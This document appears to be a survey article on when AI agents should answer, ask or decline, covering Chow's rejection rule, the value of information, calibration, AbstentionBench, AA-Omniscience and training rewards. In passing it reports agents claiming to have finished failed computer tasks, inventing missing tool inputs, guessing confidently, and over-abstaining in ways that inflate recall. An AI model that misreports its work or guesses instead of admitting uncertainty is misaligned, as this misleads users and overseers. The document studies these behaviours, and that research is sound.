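# Abstention and Information Seeking in AI Agents and Their Effect on Performance

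## When an agent should act, ask or decline

An AI agent pursues a goal by taking steps, such as searching the web, editing a file or sending a message, and uses the outcome of each step to choose the next. Most current agents consist of a large language model inside a harness, the software that gives the model its tools, memory and instructions. Agents often start work without knowing everything the task requires. An unsure agent can guess, or it can abstain, which means declining to answer or act, or saying that the task is impossible as given. It can also seek information, by taking a step to learn something the task requires, or defer, by passing all or part of the task to a person or a stronger system.

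Much of the argument for abstention is about trust, since users can rely more on an agent's answers when fewer of them are wrong. Two separate questions are whether being able to ask or decline also helps an agent complete more tasks, and how any gain compares with the gain from a larger model or more computation.

The request "book a flight to London", an example from Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) in *Value of Information*, leaves out the traveller's budget, preferred departure time and tolerance for layovers. The agent could guess and buy the cheapest ticket, refuse, or ask. Dong and colleagues' claim that no amount of model capability can resolve such ambiguity without outside input is slightly too strong. In one of their experiments, the agent sees five earlier flight choices by the same user, and a stronger model will presumably infer more from them. But the claim holds if, for example,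 the traveller has to land before noon on a particular Tuesday and no record mentions it.

### Reasons for being unsure

An agent can be unsure about this booking for several reasons. It may lack knowledge that a search would provide, such as which London airport has the quicker train to the hotel. The task may be underspecified, meaning that the request lacks information only the traveller can supply. The answer may be unknowable, as when the agent is asked in March whether a June flight will leave on time. The agent's tools may also be inadequate, for example if it can look up fares but can't pay for them. In the last two cases, further effort is wasted, and it is more useful for the agent to tell the traveller what it can't find out or do.

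Statisticians traditionally divide uncertainty into epistemic (the model does not know something it could learn) and aleatoric (the data are noisy or incomplete in a way that more learning will not fix). Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, argued that this division breaks down for agents that converse. Uncertainty about a traveller's unstated budget, for example, seems irreducible if the model can only answer, but the model can reduce it by asking. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, a survey by Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), matches sources of uncertainty to remedies: clarification for an ambiguous request, retrieval or deferral for missing knowledge, and repeated queries or a second source for an unreliable tool. A single confidence score is not enough to choose among these remedies, because an agent that is 40% sure of its answer might need to run a search or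 to ask the user.

Agents sometimes act when they should ask. *AgentAbstain* (2026) cites an earlier test, Noisy-ToolBench, in which agents tended to make up missing tool-call inputs instead of asking for them.

### The rule for declining

Suppose a right answer earns 1, a wrong one costs *c*, and declining earns 0. If the agent is right with probability *p*, answering is worth *p* − (1 − *p*)*c* on average. This exceeds zero only when *p*(1 + *c*) > *c*, so the agent should answer only if

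*p* > *c* / (1 + *c*).

When errors carry no penalty, the threshold is zero and the agent should always guess. The threshold rises to 0.5 when the penalty for an error equals the reward for a right answer (*c* = 1), to 0.75 at *c* = 3 and to 0.9 at *c* = 9.

The rule goes back to the engineer C. K. Chow's work on machines that read printed characters. *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions* (Chow, 1957) applied statistical decision theory to reading worn or smudged print and sought to minimize errors at a given rejection rate. *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) then gave an optimum rejection rule and a general relation between the error and rejection rates. Textbook versions assign a loss of 1 to an error and a smaller loss *d* to a rejection, and accept the most likely label only if its probability exceeds 1 − *d*. This is the same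 threshold as above, because declining scores 1 less than a correct answer and an error scores 1 + *c* less, which gives *d* = 1/(1 + *c*) when the loss from an error is scaled to 1. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) adds that with a threshold of 0.8, it makes no difference whether the probability is 0.88 or 0.96. The agent needs to know only whether the probability exceeds the threshold.

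Language models have been poor at applying the rule unaided. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) told models from 2025 the penalty for a wrong answer, which went as high as 100. The models declined hardly more often as the penalty rose, and explicitly telling them to use their own confidence in deciding changed almost nothing. The researchers then applied the threshold themselves, using the confidence the models stated. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, this raised GPT-5-mini's average score at penalties of 10 and above from −0.54 to −0.09 (on a scale adjusted for the size of the penalty). Declining every question would have scored 0. The models were therefore failing to act on their confidence, which was also too high. One way to address both faults is to use the same scoring as a training reward.

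### What a question is worth

Now suppose the agent can ask the user a question, with a penalty *k* for the user's time and annoyance. In this example, *c* = 3, *k* = 0.2, and the probability of success is 0.4 without the answer and 0.9 with it.

- Guessing is worth 0.4 − 0.6 × 3 = −1.4.
- Declining is worth 0.
- Asking and then acting is worth 0.9 − 0.1 × 3 − 0.2 = 0.4.

The agent should ask. Decision theorists use "value of information" for the improvement an answer brings, before subtracting the penalty for asking. Dong and colleagues credit the idea to Raiffa and Schlaifer (1961) and Howard (1966). Here the value is 0.6, because the agent's best option without asking was to decline and earn nothing. If the agent were already 90% sure and an answer would make it 95% sure, the value would be only 0.2, and asking would just break even.

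When *c* is zero, errors carry no penalty, so declining has no use. Asking is still worth 0.7, compared with 0.4 for guessing. Asking can raise the chance of success, so it can improve the score under any scoring scheme, including a plain count of tasks solved.

The figure of 0.9 is an average over the replies the user might give. In general, the agent has to find the best action after each possible reply and weight the results by how likely the replies are. Dong and colleagues had language models do this. The model proposes questions, estimates the probability of each reply, revises its beliefs accordingly, and asks the best question if its value exceeds the penalty for asking. They tested the method on a form of Twenty Questions that mixed guessing an animal, worth 1, with diagnosing a disease, worth 10. With a penalty of 0.01 per question, it scored 14.14, against 11.49 for the best-tuned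 version of a simpler rule, which asks until confidence passes a threshold. The simpler rule ignores the stakes, so it requires the same confidence for an animal as for a disease.

A fact can also be important and still not worth asking about. *From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) presents 43 planning tasks in which a human or simulated operator holds facts missing from the agent's records. An optimisation program computes what each fact is worth. In one task, the agent plans a blend of sweets. The true price of glucose syrup lowers the best attainable profit from $3,250 to $2,800, but the best blend stays the same, so asking about it wouldn't improve the plan. The true price of maltose does change the best blend, so the agent should ask about it. The benchmark pairs many useful facts with "twins" that sound just as relevant but don't change the best plan.

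Four current models uncovered 39–52% of the useful facts and 32–41% of the twins, so their questions only slightly favoured useful facts. Their first plans were impossible to carry out on 58–98% of tasks. In the full-information condition, where the agent receives all the missing facts at the start, the share fell to 5–28%. The models could plan well enough when given the facts, but they failed to obtain them by asking. Some of that failure comes from the rules of the test, since the operator answers only questions about specific objects and gives no useful answer to "is there anything else I should know?", though a real dispatcher might.

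### Calibration, discrimination and coverage

These calculations all assume that the probability of being right is known. *Multiple Reject Thresholds*, a study of image classifiers, showed that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the probabilities it uses contain errors. An agent's probabilities always contain errors, which can be of more than one kind.

A model is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. Discrimination is how well its confidence separates the cases it will get right from those it will get wrong. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) shows that a model can have perfect calibration and no discrimination, as when it is right 60% of the time and reports a confidence of 0.6 on every question. Because its confidence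 never varies, no penalty *c* can make the rule reject only this model's errors. With *c* = 3 the model declines every question, including the 60% it would have got right, and with *c* = 1 it answers every question, including the 40% it gets wrong.

The usual measure of discrimination is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Chance gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. AUROC depends only on how confidence ranks the answers, so a model can also discriminate well and be badly calibrated, as *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) points out when explaining why it uses the measure. Poor calibration is a smaller problem than poor discrimination, because one can adjust the confidence threshold to compensate.

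An agent with weak discrimination (a low AUROC) can't reliably tell its correct answers from its wrong ones. To keep its error rate low, it has to give up a lot of coverage, the share of tasks it attempts. Yona and colleagues simulated a well-calibrated model with a 25% error rate and an AUROC of 0.71. Cutting its errors to 5% meant discarding 52% of its correct answers. At an AUROC of 0.85, the highest they found in published work on factual questions, the loss is still about 28%, and it drops below 5% only at 0.95 or higher. These figures are for models answering from memory, without tools.

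The widest recent comparison for agents is *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), which tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 and asked each to rate its confidence after finishing a task. Calibration improved noticeably over the period. Discrimination generally improved on τ-bench, a simulation of customer service, but not on GAIA, a set of open-ended assistant tasks, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones. *CURA* (2026) found a related problem in agents that operate a computer. In 64 of 71 failed runs, the agent ended by claiming it had finished.

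Rabanser and colleagues measured confidence after the work, but an agent deciding whether to ask needs it beforehand. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) compared the two and found that confidence stated in advance was generally a weaker predictor of correctness. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 on mathematics, the AUROC was 0.500 before solving, no better than chance, and 0.791 afterwards. The gap was modest for factual recall.

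In a long task, good calibration at each step does not give a good estimate for the whole. In an example from Lin and colleagues, an agent takes two steps, each with a 50% chance of success, and reports 0.5 both times. Multiplying these estimates gives 0.25, but the true chance of finishing is 0.5 if both steps depend on the same hidden fact, and zero if one step succeeds exactly when the other fails.

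### Senses of "better performance"

Suppose an agent attempts 100 tasks, solves 60 and gets 40 wrong. If it could decline tasks and declined exactly those 40, it would still solve 60. If it instead asked a question on each of the 40, and the replies let it solve 25 of them, it would solve 85 in total and decline the other 15.

| Agent | Solved | Wrong | Coverage | Accuracy on attempts | Score at *c* = 3, *k* = 0.2 |
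|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always guesses | 60 | 40 | 100% | 60% | −60 |
| Declines 40 | 60 | 0 | 60% | 100% | 60 |
| Asks on 40, then declines 15 | 85 | 0 | 85% | 100% | 77 |

Declining raised accuracy on attempted tasks from 60% to 100% and the penalised score by 120 points, but the agent solved no additional tasks. A paper could truthfully report either increase as an improvement in performance, which is why Yona and colleagues recommend tracking overall accuracy and accuracy on attempts together. On a fixed list of separate tasks, declining cannot increase the number solved, and it lowers that number if the agent, as is realistic, sometimes declines tasks it could have solved. Benchmarks that include impossible tasks and count a refusal as the correct result are an exception, because declining those tasks counts as solving them. The 25 extra tasks in the last row are a real gain in capability,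 but they would show that the agent knows its limits only if it beat a random-asking control, which asks equally often but at random moments.

Declining alone can raise the number of tasks solved when tasks share a budget, because effort saved on a hopeless task goes to another. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) replayed recorded runs of coding agents under a fixed allowance of tokens, the chunks of text that models read and write. With two million tokens, a policy that chose which tasks to attempt solved 162, while one that took the tasks in turn solved 53. The policy that chose tasks was a separate program, and such results apply mainly where it can use repeated attempts or another model's record on the same tasks. An agent would have less information about a task it was meeting for the first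 time.

In the same study, abandoning runs midway did not help, because early monitors of live runs could barely tell which attempts at a given task would fail. Their AUROC within tasks was 0.50–0.55, where 0.50 is chance. On one of the datasets, they would have needed about 0.84–0.93 for early stopping to increase the number of tasks solved. AUROC pooled across tasks can hide this weakness. Suppose an agent solves one task in nine of ten attempts and another in one of ten. A predictor that knows only which task is harder reaches an AUROC of 0.90 over all twenty runs, but 0.50 within either task.

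In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) let agents declare a task impossible partway through. Stopping then saved 28–64% of the tokens spent on failed runs but lowered the success rate by 1.6–4.2 percentage points. The experiment did not use the saved tokens on other tasks, so agents solved fewer tasks overall. The models were also slow to recognize failure. On failing runs, they still put feasibility above 70% after using 60% of the budget. Refusing before starting looks more promising when a task is plainly impossible. In *CURA*, a preliminary check refused 20 of 27 impossible tasks and no feasible ones. Each correct refusal took one step and cost $0.007, while the impossible tasks it missed averaged 31 steps and $0.369.

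The other situation is a long task in which one error spoils what follows. If a model completes each step with probability *p* and never corrects itself, it has a 50% chance of completing ln 0.5 / ln *p* steps without an error, which is about 69 steps at 99% accuracy and 138 at 99.5%. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) found in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* that models can do worse than this formula predicts. They had models keep a running sum of numbers looked up in a list, and planted wrong totals in the record of earlier turns. The more errors the record contained, the less accurate the models were at turn 100. Larger models were no more resistant to this effect, but models that write out their reasoning before answering were. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) restates both findings.

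None of those models could leave a doubtful entry blank, so the benefit of declining is an inference here. The inference applies less broadly to current agents, because most of them reason before they act. But damage outside the model's memory is harder to correct by reasoning. For example, an agent that buys the wrong non-refundable ticket to London has spent the money it needed for the right one.

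### Scale-up and unfamiliar conditions

Scale-up means improving results with a larger or more heavily trained model, or with more computation per task, without adding a way to abstain or seek information. The extra computation can go into longer reasoning or into several parallel attempts whose answers the system combines. Sinha and colleagues found that combining parallel attempts did not reproduce the gains from a larger model, but both count as scale-up. Adding a search tool or letting the agent message the user is not scale-up, because it gives the agent a way to seek information. Deferring to a stronger model is a borderline case because it relies on another model's scale, and the fair comparison is with running the stronger model on every task.

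Any comparison between asking the user and using a bigger model has to state its budget. *ScienceIDE* (2026) gave fifteen agents up to an hour on scientific programming tasks. After ten minutes, OpenAI's Astra had solved 49.6% and Anthropic's Fable 25.9%. Fable overtook Astra at about 31 minutes and finished at 67.1%, at $7.90 per task, while Astra finished at 63.1%, at $3.56 per task. Whether asking the user beats using a bigger model could depend just as much on the time limit, and on the value placed on the user's time, which token counts leave out.

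Out-of-distribution conditions differ from those a system was trained on, such as a booking site with an unfamiliar layout or a game with new rules. According to the review by Kirchhof and colleagues, some researchers define epistemic uncertainty as distance from the training data. Asking for help should be most useful in these conditions, because the agent is unlikely to succeed alone. But the agent's confidence is also least reliable there. Kirchhof and colleagues cite experiments in which estimates of the noise in the data became unreliable away from the training distribution. With language models, it is often hard to tell whether a task is out of distribution, because their training data are vast and mostly undisclosed.

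## Unanswerable questions and the effect of model size (AbstentionBench)

If models learned to decline unanswerable questions just by getting larger, developers would have little reason to build abstention into agents separately. In *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested 20 language models from 2024 and early 2025. They concluded that size made almost no difference to abstention and that training models to reason made them worse at it. The conclusion about size is weaker than it sounds, partly because of other numbers in the same paper.

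The researchers, all at Meta, assembled 20 datasets containing over 35,000 unanswerable questions, mixed with answerable ones. They sorted the questions into six scenarios:

- Answer unknown, such as which country will host the 2050 Olympics.
- False premise, such as when George Orwell wrote *The Adventures of Tom Sawyer*.
- Stale, where the answer may have changed since the model's training data ended.
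- Subjective, such as who the most innovative living inventor is.
- Underspecified context, such as which of two students wants to study science, when the accompanying text doesn't mention it.
- Underspecified intent, such as when "we" last missed a basketball tournament, with no team named.

AbstentionBench counts a model as abstaining if it says it doesn't know, asks for clarification, corrects a false premise, or gives a separate answer for each reading of an ambiguous question.

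AbstentionBench mainly measures recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstains. A model that declined everything would have perfect recall, so the researchers also measured precision, the share of abstentions that fall on unanswerable questions. Precision was close to 100% on most datasets, which means the models rarely abstained on answerable questions, so the researchers concentrated on recall.

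A small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, judged whether each response was an abstention. It agreed with human labels on 88% of a sample. Its instructions included the correct label for each question, which might have biased its judgments of unclear responses toward that label and inflated both recall and precision. Differences of a point or two between models may also reflect how the judge interprets their phrasing.

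### Making a question unanswerable

AbstentionBench takes most of its datasets from earlier research and adds three new ones. One of these, GSM8K-Abstain, is based on a well-known set of school mathematics problems. A program picks out problems that have text before the final question, keeps each original, and adds a copy with that text deleted. For example, "A baker makes 60 rolls and sells 45. How many rolls are left?" would become "How many rolls are left?" The original tests whether the model can solve the problem, and the copy tests whether it abstains.

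Such a deletion is often easy to spot. Even Llama 3.1 8B abstained on 91% of the shortened GSM8K problems. It abstained on only 53% of GPQA-Abstain, a set of graduate-level science questions shortened in the same way. These questions are multiple-choice, and the list of options probably encourages the model to pick one.

For example, the reasoning model s1.1 was given a multiple-choice mathematics problem about how fast the top of a ladder is sliding down a wall when it is 3 metres above the ground. The problem left out the ladder's length and the speed of its foot. The model wrote that the length was missing, but then tried lengths of 5, 3√2 and 6 metres and chose 6√2 metres per second from the options.

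### Three comparisons with scale-up

AbstentionBench compared model sizes using Meta's Llama 3.1 models. Averaged over the datasets, abstention recall was 66% with 8 billion parameters, 64% with 70 billion and 68% with 405 billion. Accuracy on the answerable questions also improved little, rising from 70% to 74%, so the comparison doesn't show that abstention lags behind other abilities as models grow.

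Reasoning training had a much larger effect. DeepSeek R1 Distill, a version of Llama 3.3 70B trained to write out long reasoning, had a recall of 46%, compared with 66% for the original. s1.1, built in a similar way on Qwen 2.5 32B, had a recall of 43%, compared with 71%. These drops of 20 and 28 points average 24, so the reported average drop of 24% is in percentage points. Accuracy rose by three points in the first pair and five in the second.

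These are only two pairs, and both reasoning models are modified versions of open models. OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model from the start, had a recall of 66%, about the same as the ordinary models, but there is no version of o1 without reasoning to compare it with. The set-up may also have contributed to the drop. The researchers cut off reasoning after about 4,000 tokens and, for s1.1, inserted "Final Answer:" before the response, which seems likely to discourage a model from saying that there is no answer.

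In the third comparison, the researchers varied how long models could reason. They cut off s1.1's reasoning at limits ranging from 512 to 4,096 tokens. Accuracy improved with more reasoning, but recall stayed flat on GSM8K-Abstain and fell on another set of flawed mathematics problems. DeepSeek R1 Distill showed a similar pattern on the harder datasets. The results for o1 were mixed. On GPQA-Abstain, its recall was 63% at low reasoning effort, 78% at medium and 60% at high.

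### What each training stage does

The developers of the Tülu 3 models released a copy after each stage of training, so the stages can be examined separately. All the models start from a Llama 3.1 base model, which has only learned to predict text. Supervised fine-tuning then trains the model on example responses, and preference training (DPO) teaches it to favour the better of two responses. The last stage, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, reinforces answers that a program can confirm are correct, as in mathematics. Kirichenko and colleagues report the following averages for the two sizes.

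| After this stage | Accuracy, 8B | Recall, 8B | Accuracy, 70B | Recall, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 42% | 44% | 50% | 49% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 65% | 43% | 70% | 57% |
| Preference training | 74% | 53% | 79% | 67% |
| Verifiable rewards | 75% | 51% | 79% | 66% |

Preference training raised recall by ten points at both sizes, while training with verifiable rewards lowered it by one or two. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that rewarding only clear-cut correct answers teaches models to answer even when they should abstain. This fits the rule for declining, since a reward with no penalty for errors sets the confidence threshold for answering at zero. But such a small drop is weak evidence, and it is much smaller than the drops for the two reasoning models above.

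The averages also don't show how results differed between scenarios. In the 8B model, supervised fine-tuning sharply reduced recall on questions with underspecified context, perhaps because the training examples included few of them. These questions are the closest in the benchmark to the incomplete requests that agents receive. Some of Tülu's scores may be inflated because its training data included examples from one of the benchmark's sources.

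The Tülu figures are also evidence against the claim that scale doesn't help. The 70B model leads the 8B model by five points before this training and by 14 or 15 points after each stage. Meta's own Llama 3.1 8B has 66% recall, which Tülu reaches only at 70B. So size can help when the training stays the same, but different training can make up for a nearly ninefold difference in size.

### Other studies of size

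Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, also found that larger models abstained more. They gave five reasoning models competition mathematics problems that had been made unanswerable, for example by deleting a key fact or adding an impossible condition. The prompt explicitly allowed "I don't know" as an answer. DeepSeek's R1-Distill-Qwen abstained on 21% of these problems at 7B and 37% at 14B, and Qwen3 abstained on 47% at 8B and 54% at 14B. Both DeepSeek models solved about 70% of the answerable problems, so the larger one abstained more but was no more accurate on problems that had an answer.

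The models cover a narrow range, though, and on an easier set of problems the larger model in each pair gained only about two points. Responses longer than 10,000 tokens also counted as failures, and the larger models used fewer tokens on the flawed problems, so some of their advantage may come from finishing sooner.

In many of the failures, the models had noticed the flaw. When the researchers interrupted runs that would never have finished and asked for an answer, more than half produced a correct "I don't know" at some point. A simple classifier using the models' internal activations could also separate answerable from unanswerable problems, in most cases with over 80% accuracy by the end of the reasoning. Another test is less convincing because it asked the models to explain why a problem was unanswerable, which told them that it was. The overall pattern resembles Wang and colleagues'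 finding that models fail to act on their own stated confidence.

Liu and colleagues then made a small addition to the harness, a monitor that detects these signs and prompts the model to abstain. With it, the 7B DeepSeek model abstained on 74% of the flawed problems, while its accuracy on the answerable ones fell by about two points. Doubling the model's size had raised abstention only to 37%.

Results vary more when the questions depend on what a robot has seen. In *When Robots Should Say "I Don't Know"*, Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) asked 50 volunteers to write questions for a household robot. Of the 500 questions, 32.4% lacked information needed to answer them. Their benchmark, AbstainEQA, pairs 1,636 unanswerable questions about filmed or simulated homes with 1,636 answerable ones. For instance, "What is on the white cabinet?" is unanswerable if the home has several white cabinets.

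People abstained on 91% of the unanswerable questions. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, abstained on 43%, GPT-5 on 22% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 1%. The open model Qwen3-VL-4B, with 4 billion parameters, abstained on 27%, more than GPT-5. The gap between people and models was widest for questions like the one about the cabinets, where people abstained 89% of the time and no model exceeded 11%. In a test where a robot had to explore the home, unclear questions lowered its success at reaching the right place from 77% to 61% and made it process 43% more camera frames.

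Wu and colleagues concluded that size improves abstention within a model family but not across families. In their Qwen3-VL results, however, recall rose from 24% at 2B to 34% at 8B, then fell to 31% at 32B. Precision rose throughout, from 67% to 88%, so the 32B model declined to answer slightly less often than the 8B model but was more often right when it did. At 4B and above, versions trained to reason before answering had lower recall than the ordinary versions, by nearly ten points at 32B. This supports AbstentionBench's finding about reasoning, using different models and a different kind of question.

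The study also shows that recall alone can be misleading. A prompt encouraging Qwen2.5-VL-7B to abstain raised recall from 29% to 76% but lowered precision from 77% to 57%. The model still chose correctly between answering and declining on about 60% of questions. With a more detailed prompt, one robot system reached 99.5% recall and 50% precision. Since half the questions were unanswerable, refusing every question would have scored about the same.

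The fine-tuned model scored better, with both recall and precision above 80%, but its scores barely changed when the researchers replaced the images with random ones. The model had learned which wordings tend to appear in unanswerable questions, so whether it answered or declined a question didn't depend on what the robot had seen.

### Knowledge tests that penalise wrong answers

AbstentionBench's original results stop at early 2025. For models from late 2026, the best evidence comes from AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge maintained by the AI benchmarking company Artificial Analysis. All its questions have answers, so it tests whether a model recognizes gaps in its own knowledge rather than flaws in the question. A model could do well on one kind of test and badly on the other.

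*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) described the first version of the benchmark, which has 6,000 difficult questions on 42 topics, including law, medicine and software. The models have no tools and are prompted to answer only if confident. A correct answer scores 1, a wrong answer scores −1, and a partly correct answer or declining scores 0. The overall score is the average of these multiplied by 100. This is the rule for declining with *c* = 1, so a model should answer whenever it is more than 50% sure.

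Artificial Analysis also reports a "hallucination rate". Of the questions a model did not get right, this is the share it answered wrongly instead of declining or giving a partly right answer. It is therefore different from the share of all answers that are wrong. The table below gives some results from the launch in November 2025 and from late 2026. The last column, which leaves out partly right answers, and some of the other entries are derived from the published figures.

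| Model | Version of test | Right | Wrong | Hallucination rate | Right when it answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high) | 1 | 39% | 49% | 81% | 44% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 1 | 36% | 31% | 49% | 54% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 1 | 16% | 22% | 26% | 42% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1 | 67% | 24% | 73% | 74% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 1.1 | 79% | 12% | 57% | 87% |

Claude 4.5 Haiku, a small model, had a far lower hallucination rate than GPT-5 and declined to answer much more often, but the answers it gave were no more accurate. At launch, only three of the 36 models scored above zero, so a model that declined every question would have scored zero and placed fourth.

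Scores then rose quickly. Artificial Analysis reported that the best score on the original questions rose from 4.8 at launch to 33 in the first half of 2026. GPT-6 Astra later scored 44. The highest accuracy rose from 39% to 57% and then 67%. Much of this improvement came from models knowing more. Fable 5.1 got nearly twice as many questions right as Claude 4.1 Opus, the leader at launch, but guessed wrongly on a larger share of the questions it didn't get right. With the older model's hallucination rate, it would have scored about 51 instead of 43.

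In October 2026, Artificial Analysis removed questions from AA-Omniscience that had become too easy and added new ones, so scores on version 1.1 are not comparable with earlier ones. Fable 5.2 now leads with a score of 67 (Artificial Analysis, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, 2026). Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra is second in accuracy but has a hallucination rate of 59%, and that the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol has a rate of 55%. Even though they are told to decline when unsure, some of the most knowledgeable models give wrong answers to more than half of the questions they can't answer correctly.

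Models of very different sizes have the lowest hallucination rates. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon each have a rate of 4%, followed by LFM3-1.7B, with only 1.7 billion parameters, at 8%. On the earlier version, a model with 1 billion parameters had the lowest rate, at 1%. A small model can achieve this by declining nearly every question, so the hallucination rate, like recall, can reward over-abstention.

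Gemini 4 Carbon's caution may also reduce the number of questions it answers correctly. Versions of Fable 5.2 hold the top three scores, the lowest of which is 64. With its hallucination rate of 4%, Gemini would have beaten that score if it had answered more than about 66% of the questions correctly. Since it isn't in the top three, its accuracy must be lower than that, compared with 79% for Fable. Some of the gap is presumably due to knowledge that Gemini lacks, and some may be due to questions that it declined but could have answered. Which model is better depends on the penalty for errors. At *c* = 3, Fable would score about 43, and Gemini would overtake it by answering about half the questions correctly.

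Training probably explains more of these differences than size. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* reported that the earlier Gemini 3 Pro Preview had 54% accuracy and a hallucination rate of 88% on the first version. The new questions alone can't explain a fall from 88% to 4%, and nothing in the other results suggests that a larger model alone would produce it. Among open models, the blog post *Bigger models are not the way* (arrowtsx.dev, 2026) listed a hallucination rate of 94% for DeepSeek V4 Pro, which has 1.6 trillion parameters, and 28% for GLM-5.2, which has less than half as many. Size seems to matter more for knowledge. At the launch, Artificial Analysis (2025) suggested that Grok 4's 3 trillion parameters might explain its lead in accuracy.

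Larger models generally have more knowledge, but they aren't reliably better at declining. Size helped in some families whose members had similar training, but a change in training could outweigh its effect. It is less clear whether the models that decline most often also decline the right questions. AA-Omniscience doesn't test this, because it asks each question only once, with declining allowed. A test could ask each question twice, once allowing the model to decline and once requiring an answer. If the model got most of the declined questions wrong when forced to answer, that would show it had chosen well what to decline.

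## Training rewards that pay for admitting uncertainty

If training explains why some models decline far more often than others, developers should be able to change this by changing what they reward. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argued that the usual way of grading models teaches them to guess. Under right-or-wrong grading, a correct answer scores 1, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both score 0. Guessing therefore scores more on average than declining whenever the guess has any chance of being right, even if that chance is about 1 in 365, as with a random guess at someone's birthday. Being able to search doesn't remove this incentive, because when a search fails, guessing still scores more on average than admitting that the answer wasn't found.

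Kalai and colleagues checked ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". One of the nine was SWE-bench, which tests whether a model can fix bugs in real software. They proposed that benchmark instructions state the penalty for wrong answers, to make clear how confident a model must be before answering.

The mathematics is hard to dispute, but the effect of grading on models' behaviour is less certain, because Kalai and colleagues didn't train models under different grading schemes and compare how they behaved.

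OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a post accompanying the paper, compared two models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The newer model, gpt-5-thinking-mini, got 22% right, got 26% wrong, and declined 52%. The older o4-mini got 24% right, got 75% wrong, and declined 1%. By accuracy alone, o4-mini is slightly better, but a penalty of only 0.05 points per wrong answer would reverse the ranking. Out of every 100 questions, o4-mini attempted 51 more and got only two more right. If the two models are about equally able to answer these questions, gpt-5-thinking-mini declined mostly questions it would have got wrong. But they are different models, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the training reward.

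SimpleQA also provides a counterexample to AbstentionBench's finding that reasoning makes models abstain less. OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* reported that the reasoning models o1-mini and o1-preview declined to answer more often than gpt-4o-mini and gpt-4o, perhaps because reasoning helped them recognize what they didn't know.

### Scoring refusals and errors differently

Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of the reward directly in *TruthRL*. They trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B on CRAG, a set of factual questions, with and without documents retrieved by search. One version of the training used a right-or-wrong reward of 1 for a correct answer and −1 for anything else. The other used a three-way reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for declining to answer and −1 for a wrong answer.

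The training method, GRPO, has the model respond to the same question several times and compares each response's reward with the group's average. Responses that score above the average become more likely, and those below it become less likely. If a group consists of one response that declines and one that is wrong, both score −1 under the right-or-wrong reward, so training favors neither. Under the three-way reward, declining scores 0 and the wrong answer scores −1. Declining is then above the average of −0.5, so it becomes more likely.

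If the group has more right answers than wrong ones, the average reward is above 0, and declining becomes less likely. The three-way reward therefore favours declining only when the model is wrong more often than right, which is the rule for declining with *c* = 1.

The results for Llama on CRAG, with retrieved documents, were as follows.

| Training | Right | Wrong | Declined | Right when it answered |
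|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% | 53% |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% | 60% |
| Three-way reward | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% | 74% |

The same model, trained on the same questions, almost stopped declining to answer under one reward but declined about a quarter of the questions under the other. This supports Kalai and colleagues' argument.

The three-way reward also appears to have raised accuracy by eight points, but the right-or-wrong reward raised it by more than eleven. The gain came from the training in general, and rewarding errors less than refusals reduced it. For both models, with and without retrieval, the right-or-wrong reward produced 6 to 10 more correct answers per hundred than the three-way reward, averaged over four sets of questions. Compared with the models before training, the three-way reward raised average accuracy only for Llama with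 retrieval, from 38% to 44%. In the other three cases, accuracy fell by one to four points.

Three of those four question sets were not used in training, and errors decreased on those too. On MuSiQue, where each question requires combining several facts, Llama's wrong answers fell from 73% to 16% with retrieval, while its right answers rose from 12.5% to 15%. On GSM8K, the school mathematics problems, accuracy rose from 83.0% to 84.6% and refusals from 0.7% to 2.7%, so the model hadn't simply learned to decline everything unfamiliar.

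Wei and colleagues also applied the reward to models of different sizes. On CRAG with retrieval, Qwen2.5 32B got 56% right and 27% wrong without the training, while the 7B model with the training got 50% right and 17% wrong. Subtracting the percentage wrong from the percentage right gives the trained 7B model a score of 33 and the untrained 32B model 29, although the 32B model answered more questions correctly. Training the 32B model raised its score to 40, with 58% right.

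According to OpenAI, a small model might do well at declining because its limits can be easier to identify. For example, a model with no Māori can simply decline a question in Māori, while a model with some Māori has to estimate whether it has enough to answer.

### Penalizing misstated confidence

The three-way reward teaches a model whether to answer, but not how sure it is. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained models to state a confidence *q*, between 0 and 1, with every answer. The reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus the squared error of the confidence:

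- A right answer earns 1 − (1 − *q*)².
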